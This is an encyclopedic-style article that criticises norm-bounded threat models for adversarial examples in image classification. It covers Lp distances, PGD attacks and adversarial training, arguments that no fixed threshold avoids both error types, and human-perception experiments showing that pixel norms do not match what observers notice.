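# Criticisms of norm-bounded threat models for adversarial examples

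## What a norm-bounded threat model is and why it became standard

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by amounts that are hard to see. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich.

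Researchers who study such attacks, or defences against them, need a rule for how much the attacker may change an input. That rule is part of the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In most work on images the rule is a norm bound, which allows any change whose numerical size stays below a fixed limit. Critics object that such a limit excludes changes that people would find harmless and allows changes that people notice or that alter what the input shows.

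### The standard formulation

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, write the attacker's problem in the form that most of the literature shares:

maximise ℓ(x, y, θ) over x, subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image, y is its correct label (the one careful human judges would give) and θ is the model's parameters. The loss ℓ grows as the probability the model assigns to the correct label falls. The function d measures the distance between two images, and the threshold ε is the largest distance allowed between the altered image and the original. The allowed set contains every change that satisfies the inequality. Many papers write x for the original and x + δ for the altered input, where δ is the perturbation, so the constraint becomes ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

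A variant looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. It needs no threshold in advance, but deciding whether the distance found is small still requires one.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The distance d is usually an Lp norm. For a perturbation with n values δ₁ to δₙ, the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change. L0 counts the values that changed. It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.

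Three pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image might change by +3, −4 and +12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so these changes become 3/255, −4/255 and 12/255. The table compares this perturbation with one that shifts all 784 pixels by 8/255.

| Norm | Three pixels changed by 3, −4 and 12 | All 784 pixels changed by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 784 |
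| L1 | 19/255 ≈ 0.075 | 6272/255 ≈ 24.6 |
| L2 | 13/255 ≈ 0.051 | 224/255 ≈ 0.88 |
| L∞ | 12/255 ≈ 0.047 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

The change to three pixels is much smaller than the change to the whole picture under three of the norms, but larger under L∞. An L∞ threshold of 8/255 forbids the three-pixel change and permits the other. The choice of norm also affects what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, points out that an L1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels, which resemble salt-and-pepper noise.

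A common L∞ threshold for colour photographs is 8/255. Each pixel stores red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under this threshold, an attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3 per cent of the full range in either direction. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once.

### Attacking, training and proving within the bound

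Nobody can try every allowed change. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each has 3,072 values. With up to 17 permitted levels for each value, the number of allowed versions of one photograph can run to nearly 3,800 digits. Attackers therefore follow the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's reference attack:

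xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

At each step the attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss L. The projection Π then brings the result back into the allowed set, which for L∞ just means clipping each value to within ε of its original value.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem, where S is the allowed set and E the average over the data:

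min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation fits the model's parameters to the perturbed images the attack produces. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the model on the perturbed versions with their original labels.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers report accuracy under the attacks they tried, and the figure depends on how strong those attacks were. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The same architecture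 reached 95.2% on unaltered images when trained in the ordinary way, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on those images.

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Certified robustness is a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where f(x) is the label the model assigns. The proof is short for a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and picks a class by its sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the most damaging L∞ perturbation shifts this score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is further from zero than that, no allowed perturbation can change the label.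 Deep networks are much harder to certify, and Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that every attempt up to then had needed approximations.

A certificate guarantees robustness only to perturbations in the allowed set, and robust accuracy and adversarial training are limited to the same set. If the set is badly chosen, even a correct proof doesn't show that the model is robust to the perturbations that matter.

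### How the bound took its present form

The distance limit is older than the term "adversarial example". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) let an attacker alter a malicious file as long as d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max. They wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or costs, and did not justify the limit by invisibility. Their main case was malware in PDF files, which were classified by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so they allowed only additions and used L1 to count them. They then raised d_max from 0 to 50 and plotted how many malicious files escaped detection. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier.

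Biggio and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, making it read a 3 as a 7. In one version of the attack, an extra term drew the image towards real 7s, and the result was a visible mixture of the two digits. This was not considered a flaw, because the limit on the size of the change represented how much work the attacker was willing to do. Their algorithm already included the essential step of PGD, projecting the search back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it left.

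Szegedy and colleagues, working at about the same time, instead wanted to know whether a network's labels are stable in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label. They measured the distance and set no threshold for it. Across 64 AlexNet examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that such tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class", which is hard to fault for changes of that size.

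Goodfellow and colleagues made the case for L∞ a year later. A digital image with 8 bits per value discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier has no reason to respond to a perturbation if every element is below that precision. L∞ is the natural way to state this condition because it limits each value separately. Their explanation of adversarial examples also relies on the fact that the L∞ norm doesn't grow with the number of inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, a perturbation of L∞ size ε can shift the score by εmn, which does grow with n, so many individually negligible changes add up to a large effect.

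This argument from precision justifies only very small thresholds. For their demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to match the smallest bit of the image encoding. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels. In a footnote, they defend that figure separately, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. This may well be right, but it is an argument about legibility, not the precision of the sensor. The later convention of 8/255 also exceeds what the precision argument would justify, by a factor of eight.

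Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the choice of L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary". They observed that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the whole image by ε have the same L∞ norm, though nobody would see the two changes as equally large. Still, they considered this a technical point of little practical importance.

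The min-max formulation of 2017 probably made the norm bound standard. It gave attackers and defenders a single objective, in which the set of allowed perturbations, S, could be any set. Mądry and colleagues wrote that for images S should capture perceptual similarity. They chose the L∞ ball because earlier work had studied it, and left "more comprehensive notions" to future research. Later work adopted their training method, reference attack and choice of ε together.

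### Three justifications that do not coincide

The most familiar defence of the bound is that it stands in for invisibility. According to Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, this requires a single p for which every image has its own threshold. An average observer must see no difference from the original below that threshold, and must see one at or above it. Ordinary practice assumes more, since papers such as that of Mądry and colleagues apply one ε to a whole collection of images. Carlini and Wagner conceded that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and used L0, L2 and L∞ mainly because earlier papers had. Sen and colleagues tested the single-p hypothesis on human observers and rejected it.

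A bound can also serve as a guarantee that the correct label has not changed. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, because a digit covered in grey smudges may still plainly be a 3. Adversarial training depends on this guarantee because the min-max formula keeps the label y fixed while δ ranges over the entire allowed set, and no human checks the label of the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as one that "copies labels from nearby points". If the set is too large, the copied labels are wrong. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case of an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Once every pixel may move by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the label from a grey image.

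Then there is mathematical convenience, which has nothing to do with human observers. If one approximates the loss by a straight line around the input, the best perturbation under each norm has a simple exact form, which *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets out. Write g for the gradient of the loss and n for the number of input values:

- under L∞, δ = ε · sign(g), so every value moves by the full amount;
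- under L2, δ = ε√n · g/‖g‖₂, so the perturbation points along the gradient;
- under L1, the attacker spends a total budget of εn on the values with the greatest influence.

The factors √n and n make the budgets comparable because a perturbation that moves every value by ε has an L2 size of ε√n and an L1 size of εn. No such formula exists for "all changes a person would overlook". It is reasonable to study a simplified problem for convenience, and the exact proof for linear classifiers depends on the simplification, but convenience is no reason to think that real attackers will stay within the ball.

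Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with pixel norms. Of these, about 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The survey is small and covers influential work up to 2019, so its results can't be generalized to the whole field. But influential papers are the ones later authors copy, and following other papers was the most common reason the survey found.

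Such bounds were still in ordinary use in late 2026. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) built a detector for attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The attacker must cause a wrong prediction without changing the image's correct label, and may change each pixel value by at most 3/255. The same limit applies in training, development and testing, with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) combined two kinds of limit in tests on ten models trained to resist attack. The average change per value may not exceed 4/255, and each location in the image has its own cap, drawn at random around 12/255. They studied where in the image an attacker should use the allowed change, and raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the strongest comparable attack.

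## The two errors a distance threshold makes, and why no threshold removes both

A distance threshold divides possible changes to an image into allowed and forbidden ones, and it can make two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when it forbids a change that people would find harmless, and a false positive occurs when it allows a change that people notice or that alters the correct label.

### Two standards for a harmless change

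"Harmless" can mean that nobody notices the change, or that the correct label stays the same. The second standard is weaker, because a visible change can leave the correct label the same.

| Change | Do people notice it? | Does the correct label change? | If the allowed set includes it | If the allowed set leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign noise of L∞ size 2 on a photograph of a panda | No | No | No error | False negative |
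| The same noise at size 8 | Yes | No | Noticeable false positive | False negative by the label standard only |
| A handwritten 3 turned into a 5 by changing 20 pixels | Yes | Yes | Label-changing false positive | No error |

The panda figures are based on measurements by Sen and colleagues, whose observers began to see this kind of noise at a size of 4 on the 0–255 scale. The altered digit and the main argument against fixed thresholds come from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

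Whether the panda at size 8 counts as an error depends on what the bound is for. Sen and colleagues count it as one because a human inspector would catch the attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues instead that ε should be as large as possible while the class stays the same, so that researchers can test a model on as many inputs as possible. He calls it "a common misconception" that the perturbation has to be imperceptible. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, an opinion piece, adds that a system checking millions of faces has no inspector. The same allowed set can therefore be too large for studying stealth and too small for studying correct classification.

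Current work still conflates imperceptible changes with changes that leave human judgment the same. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a model that predicts where a person would detect faint objects in CT scans and how confidently. They require the perturbation to be imperceptible and write this as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h gives the human observer's score and chosen location. This equation is a weaker condition than imperceptibility, because an observer could see extra grain in the scan and still give the same score and location.

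A false negative is an attack the defender did not prepare for. Sen and colleagues shifted the colours of a patch of 8 by 12 pixels in a photograph of a cat. The usual L∞ threshold of 8 excludes larger shifts, but their observers noticed nothing until the shift reached 35. The classifier Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx from 20 upwards. Shifts between 20 and 35 therefore fool the classifier without people noticing, and a defence built for the threshold does not cover them. A noticeable false positive does less harm, because the defender spends effort on attacks that an inspector, if there is one, would stop. A label-changing false positive does more harm, because adversarial training then trains the model on a wrong label.

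Papers use different names for these errors. In 2020, Sen and colleagues called it a "type I" error when the threshold excludes a harmless change and a "type II" error when it allows a noticeable one. These labels are easy to read backwards because statisticians normally use "type I" for a false positive. Their 2019 version used the terms "false rejections" and "false acceptances".

### A striped picture with a bird in it

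Suppose a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Near the middle is a mid-grey bird (0.5) that, to keep the arithmetic simple, fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels. The picture is on a screen large enough for the stripes to be visible, and the task is to say whether it contains a bird.

If the whole image shifts one pixel to the right and the stripes continue at the left edge, it is still a picture of a bird on stripes. But almost every background pixel flips between black and white, so 9,890 pixels change by 1. Another 20, where the bird's outline has moved, change by 0.5, and the 90 pixels that belong to the bird both before and after don't change.

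Alternatively, we could leave the stripes where they are and paint them over the bird. This removes the bird but changes only 100 pixels, each by 0.5.

| Norm | Shifting the picture by one pixel | Erasing the bird |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9,910 | 100 |
| L1 | 9,900 | 50 |
| L2 | √9,895 ≈ 99.5 | 5 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.5 |

The erasure is the smaller change under every norm, so no threshold can allow the shift and forbid the erasure. Under L2, a threshold below 5 forbids both changes, so the shift is a false negative. A threshold of 99.5 or more allows both, so the erasure is a false positive. A threshold of at least 5 but below 99.5 makes both errors, because it allows the erasure and forbids the shift.

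Other choices of p don't help. With the pixel changes ranked from largest to smallest, each change in the shift is at least as large as the change of the same rank in the erasure. Any measure that depends only on the sizes of the changes, and grows when they grow, therefore gives the shift a distance at least as large as the erasure's.

The stripes make the example extreme. In an ordinary photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a shift of one pixel produces a much smaller distance. Both errors are still fairly common. Borji notes that slightly rotating or shifting an image can produce a large change in any Lp norm, though people barely notice it, while removing a few important edges produces a small change that can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which was an L2 change of 19. For comparison, they show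 a version with random noise of the same L2 size, which is imperceptible. They expect the problem in any collection of images that contains small objects, because covering a small object never requires a large L2 change.

### The argument of Tramèr and colleagues

The general argument needs an oracle, O, that gives every input its correct label, or ⊥ if people could not assign it to any class. For images of digits, the oracle is a panel of human judges.

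A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label, and misaligned otherwise. The striped picture shows that all the Lp norms are misaligned, since the erased picture is closer to the original than the shifted one is.

Next, take the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of x from y to another real class:

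ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥

We call the resulting input x₂. For the striped picture, ε*(x) is at most 5 under L2, and it may be less, since a fainter or half-erased bird might already not count as a bird. Where the distance is misaligned, there is also an input x₁, such as the shifted picture, that keeps the label y but is further from x than x₂. We can choose any threshold ε and train a model to be robust within it.

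- If ε > ε*(x), the allowed set contains x₂. A model that is robust at x must give every input in the set the label y, including x₂, whose correct label is something else. The model has an invariance-based adversarial example: the correct label changed and the prediction did not.
- If ε ≤ ε*(x), the set leaves out x₁. The model may misclassify x₁ even if it is perfectly robust within the threshold. (At exact equality the set already contains x₂ as well, so strictly this case needs ε < ε*(x).)

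If the threshold is above ε*(x), a model that is robust over the whole set must, by logic, be wrong about x₂, whatever its training method, architecture or amount of data. If the threshold is below ε*(x), robustness within it doesn't constrain the model at x₁, so the model might still get x₁ right for some other reason, for example because its training data included shifted pictures. Tramèr and colleagues also report experiments in which even small bounds made models worse at noticing changed labels, a result that does not follow from this argument.

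So the argument proves that robustness inside a ball is the wrong specification of correct behaviour wherever the distance is misaligned. It doesn't prove that every model must make one of the two errors, because the oracle itself, used as a classifier, makes neither. The oracle fails to be robust in the norm-bounded sense whenever ε exceeds ε*(x), since its output changes when the bird disappears.

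The definition of alignment is also very demanding. It requires a close-up of an ostrich's head to be nearer to a photograph of a distant gull over a beach than to the same close-up with the ostrich painted out. No ordinary measure of visual similarity could satisfy that, so calling a distance misaligned in this sense is a weak criticism by itself. The argument is persuasive because x₁ can be as trivial as a one-pixel shift, which any sensible defender would want the model to handle.

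Tramèr and colleagues state in their Lemma 4 that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone with an aligned distance could store one labelled example of each class, which for handwritten digits means ten pictures, and give each new input the label of the nearest example. This nearest-neighbour rule would never make a mistake, because alignment guarantees that the example with the correct label is nearer than all the others. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this distance would be aligned.

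The lemma rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut, but an imperfect one might still make far fewer errors than a pixel norm. The lemma also applies only to the label standard. A distance that predicts which changes people notice would require a good model of human vision, but not a classifier. However, a threshold set at the limit of what people notice would still exclude every visible but harmless change.

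### Adjusting the radius or the norm

One obvious fix is to give each image its own threshold, which *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) does during training. The images that end up with small thresholds lie close to a class boundary and change class once ε reaches 8 on the 0–255 scale, while others keep their class information under very large perturbations. This is good evidence against using one ε for a whole dataset.

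However, these methods set the radius without human labels, so it may lie on either side of ε*(x). *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) explains that instance-adaptive training adjusts each radius according to whether a PGD attack fools the model. MMA uses the shortest perturbation that fools the model. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shrinks the perturbation for some training samples by a preset factor between 0 and 1.

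If a trainer knew ε*(x) exactly and kept each radius just below it, all label-changing false positives would disappear. The false negatives would remain, because the radius around the striped picture has to stay below 5 and the shifted picture is 99.5 away. Tramèr and colleagues already define ε*(x) separately for each image, so using individual radii does not avoid their argument. Nor does it help when the standard is whether people notice the change, because the hypothesis that Sen and colleagues tested and rejected in 2019 allowed every image its own threshold. Even for a single image, people tolerate large changes in some directions and only very small ones in others, while a ball has the same radius in all of them.

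Choosing a better norm helps more, at least on simple images. Goodfellow compared norms on MNIST by looking for the closest pair of digits from different classes under each norm. He left out the 1s, since many of them look like 7s. He then added uniform random noise to a 4 and clipped the result to the valid brightness range. The digit is still readable as a 4.

| Norm | Distance between the closest digits of different classes | Distance from a 4 to a noisy version of it |
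|---|---|---|
| L0 | 63 | 784 |
| L1 | 19.9 | 116.0 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Only L∞ gives the harmless noise a smaller distance than the change of class. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, which stops the attacker from drawing or erasing a pen stroke by concentrating the whole change in a few pixels. Goodfellow mostly wanted to discourage the use of L2, and he noted that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

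The comparison has two gaps. First, it tests only one kind of harmless change, noise spread evenly over the image, which is the kind for which L∞ works best. L∞ works poorly for shifts, because moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns some ink into blank paper, which gives an L∞ distance close to 1. Second, 0.76 is the distance to the nearest digit in the collection, whereas ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently, whether or not that image is in the collection. The second distance can be much shorter. Tramèr and colleagues changed the labels that human judges gave to MNIST digits by altering the images within an L∞ distance of 0.3.

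A defender can also make ε very small, which removes false positives but adds false negatives. If ε is below the smallest ε*(x) in the dataset, no allowed change alters a label, and if it is below the smallest change that anyone can detect, no allowed change is noticeable. The threshold of 8 already excludes the attack on the cat photograph, and reducing it to 3, so that the panda's noise stays invisible, excludes still more changes that nobody would see in the cat. A tiny radius is a reasonable choice for studying whether a model is stable at all, which was the original interest of Szegedy and colleagues, but a defender learns little from it about the changes an attacker could make.

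### Classes that lie far apart

If different classes are far apart, a moderately sized ball around one image shouldn't reach another class, and label-changing false positives shouldn't occur. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where they took 0.1 as the typical ε, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where ε is usually 0.031. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, also against an ε of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. Each of these distances is more than twice the threshold.

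They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists for such data. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An image in the dataset is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving the image by at most r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class becomes closer than its own, and the label stays the same. In their view, models lose accuracy in adversarial training because of faults in current methods, and robustness does not require this loss.

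Yang and colleagues used this result to argue against the claim that accuracy and robustness inevitably trade off, and it is a strong reply to that claim. It doesn't affect the argument about ε*(x), because they measured distances only between images in the datasets. They acknowledge that some dogs may look like cats and that standard datasets are clean enough to leave out most such pictures. People can see that the striped picture without its bird contains no bird, whether or not any dataset includes it.

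The separation theorem shows how the error arises. On MNIST, the gap of 0.737 permits a radius r of about 0.37. The classifier in the proof gives a constant label to the whole ball of that radius around each digit in the data. If people would read an image in that ball as a different digit, the classifier mislabels it, and the benchmark contains no such image to reveal the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues similarly observe that a model can fit its training data while being too robust only if those data don't represent everything that people can label.

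### Judging the prediction by the new label

All these repairs keep the rule that a model must give the original label throughout the allowed set. One can instead change the rule. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the model's prediction at the changed input. Write h for the model, c for the correct label, x for the original and x′ for the changed input. An attack succeeds

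- under prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- under corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The min-max formula of adversarial training uses the corrupted-instance definition, since it holds the label y fixed. The three definitions agree if the model is right about x and no allowed change alters the correct label. Otherwise they can differ. For example, a perfect classifier has zero risk at any radius under the error-region definition, because it is never wrong, but it can have a high risk under the other two, because its answer changes when the correct answer changes.

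Diochnos and colleagues compared the prediction-change and error-region definitions of robustness on an artificial task. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct label is "yes" if certain bits, which the learner has to identify, are all 1. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip. Suppose the correct rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 100. By their formulas, robustness is about 50 flips under the prediction-change definition but at most 5 under the error-region definition. The attacker only has to set the 4 relevant bits to 1. The correct answer is then "yes", but the learned rule almost always still answers "no". The prediction-change definition counts this invariance error as robustness.

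Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the norm bound but count only perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged according to a reference classifier, such as human vision. They prove that accuracy and robustness do not conflict under this definition if the reference classifier is as accurate as any classifier can be, because minimising standard and adversarial risk together then still yields the best possible accuracy. Under the usual definition, the same result holds only with a margin condition, which requires that almost no input lies within ε of a change in label. When they trained linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset with a margin of 1, the error rate on unaltered data stayed at 0.3, the lowest possible for that dataset, up to ε = 1, and could rise at larger radii. They left open whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet the margin condition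 at the usual thresholds.

The two proposals treat the erased bird differently. Under the error-region definition, a model that still answers "bird" makes an error. The definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes the erased picture, so the model no longer has to answer "bird" but isn't penalized if it does.

Either definition addresses the dilemma better than changing the radius or norm does. Neither assumes that every input within the threshold keeps its original label, so raising the threshold no longer trades one error for the other. For the striped picture, one could set ε at 100, which would include the shifted version, and either judge the erased version by its new label or exclude it.

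The true class of an altered input, c(x′), is hard to determine. Adversarial training produces far too many altered images for a panel of judges to label. Diochnos and colleagues accept this and separate the definition of risk from the method of approximating it. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) sets out the same three definitions and uses the corrupted-instance one, because the true class of a changed input is usually not accessible. Researchers still use different definitions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) found none that was universally agreed, while *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines an "adversarial perturbation" as one that leaves the true label unchanged.

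Suggala and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on more data could replace the human judges. That might work for gross changes such as a missing bird. But the large network is also a neural network, so an attacker's perturbation may fool both it and the model being evaluated. The large network would then treat a harmless change as a change of label, and the definition would wrongly leave out the model's mistake.

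## Testing norms against the changes people notice

The noticing standard is easier to test than the label standard because people can say when they notice a change, and experimenters can then measure its size under any norm. Sen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2019 and analysed it further in 2020.

### Equal visibility should mean equal distance

An image x₀ can be changed to x₀ + av, where the direction v determines which pixel values change and in what proportion, and the scale a determines how strong the change is. As a increases from 0, it reaches a value aᵥ at which an average observer begins to see a difference from the original. Psychologists call this point the just-noticeable difference.

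If a distance d matches perception, the just-noticeable images x₀ + aᵥv are all the same distance from x₀, whatever the direction v. They form a sphere around x₀ whose radius is the right threshold for that image. The experimenter doesn't need to know the radius, because two directions with clearly different distances are enough to show that d doesn't match perception. An earlier experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had to fix the threshold ε in advance.

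This comparison still requires a particular p. To remove p as well, Sen and colleagues used directions in which every value either stays as it is or moves by exactly one brightness level per step. If s values move, the size of the perturbation at scale a is

‖av‖ₚ = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

If two directions change the same number of values, s, their Lp sizes share the factor s^(1/p), so they are equally far from the original only when their scales are equal, whatever p is. If people notice one of them at a smaller scale than the other, no Lp norm with p above 0 matches what they notice, including L∞, under which the size is the scale a. The same result rules out any other measure that depends only on how many values change and by how much. L0 fails because it gives a direction the same size, s, at every scale, so the change would have to be either always visible or never visible.

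### Forty-two observers and ten directions

Sen and colleagues took photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 colour values), and perturbed them in ten directions. Eight of the directions raised dark values and lowered bright ones, changing a single red value, 288 values, a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, or the whole picture. The 288 values were scattered at random, grouped around the animal's eyes or packed into a central patch of 8 by 12 pixels. The other two directions came from gradient-sign and PGD attacks on Inception V3.

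The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial began with the unaltered photograph. Pressing an arrow key strengthened the change by one step, and participants submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They could step back to the original, but they never saw the two versions side by side. In the eight constructed directions, they could give up if they still saw no change at a scale of 128. Four of the 34 trials tested whether participants were paying attention by showing a picture that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these four trials, which left 42 people.

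On the cat photograph, the median participant noticed 288 altered red values around the eyes at a scale of 37, but noticed the same number of scattered red values only at 62. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and can include the people who gave up. Colour also mattered on the panda, where people noticed 288 scattered red values at a scale of 57.5, but noticed 288 values at 31 when these were all three colours of 96 pixels. Both results remain significant after a correction for the nine tests in the paper.

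If any Lp norm with a finite p above 0 matched perception, people would also notice a change at a smaller scale when it affected more values. Under L∞, the number of values changed would make no difference. People mostly did notice changes to more values at smaller scales, but one comparison with the panda picture had the opposite result. The median participant noticed the altered central square at a scale of 6 and the altered whole picture at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

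### How far each norm is from a match

These tests show that the norms are wrong, but not by how much. In their 2020 paper Sen and colleagues therefore defined a condition number for each distance and image:

κ(d) = max over v of d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) ÷ min over v of d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀)

A perfect measure has a κ of 1. If κ is 14, people begin to notice one change at a distance 14 times as large as another.

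They estimated κ in two ways because participants gave up in 13.2% of all trials and in about half of the trials that altered a single value. The first number in each cell below uses the median threshold of the participants who noticed a change. For the second, they assigned an infinite threshold to everyone who gave up and used the first quartile, which describes the more sensitive observers.

| Image | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
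|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 / 84,379 | 142.6 / 163 | 17.8 / 20.3 | 14 / 17.1 |
| Macaw | 49,559 / 23,752 | 95.7 / 45.9 | 11.9 / 5.7 | 14.3 / 21.6 |
| Cat | 46,460 / 31,787 | 89.7 / 61.4 | 11.2 / 7.6 | 14 / 24.2 |

(The paper prints 499,559 as the first L1 figure for the macaw. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the L2 and L3 figures imply 49,559.)

The enormous L1 values come from the directions that alter a single red value. Such a change has an L1 size of at most 128, while changing every value in the picture by 9.5 has a size of about 2.5 million. Few attackers would change only one colour value of one pixel, so it makes sense to exclude these directions. The medians that Sen and colleagues published for the panda's other directions still imply a κ of at least 285 under L1, 9.4 under L2 and 3.3 under L3. Under L∞ it stays at about 14, because people noticed the scattered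 red values at 57.5 and the gradient-sign noise at 4. The single-value directions exaggerate the failure of L1 and L2, but they do not explain the failure of L∞, the norm that most work on images uses.

In the 2019 analysis, L3, which hardly anyone uses, came closest to matching observers' judgments but still matched them poorly. Sen and colleagues also tested structural similarity, earth mover's distance and distances between a neural network's internal representations, and none of these matched perception either.

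They describe their estimates of κ as lower bounds, since untested directions could be more extreme than the ten they tried. This would be strictly true if they knew each threshold exactly. But errors in the measured thresholds tend to push the largest distance up and the smallest down, so the estimate would be somewhat above 1 even for a perfect measure. Such errors seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 14 with 42 observers.

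### The cat and the panda at a threshold of 8

An L∞ threshold of 8 fails in a different way on each of the two photographs discussed earlier. The patch on the cat changes the label to "lynx" once its L∞ size reaches 20, but people don't notice it until 35, so the threshold excludes patches that change the label unnoticed. People already see the noise on the panda at 4, so the threshold allows noise that is visible.

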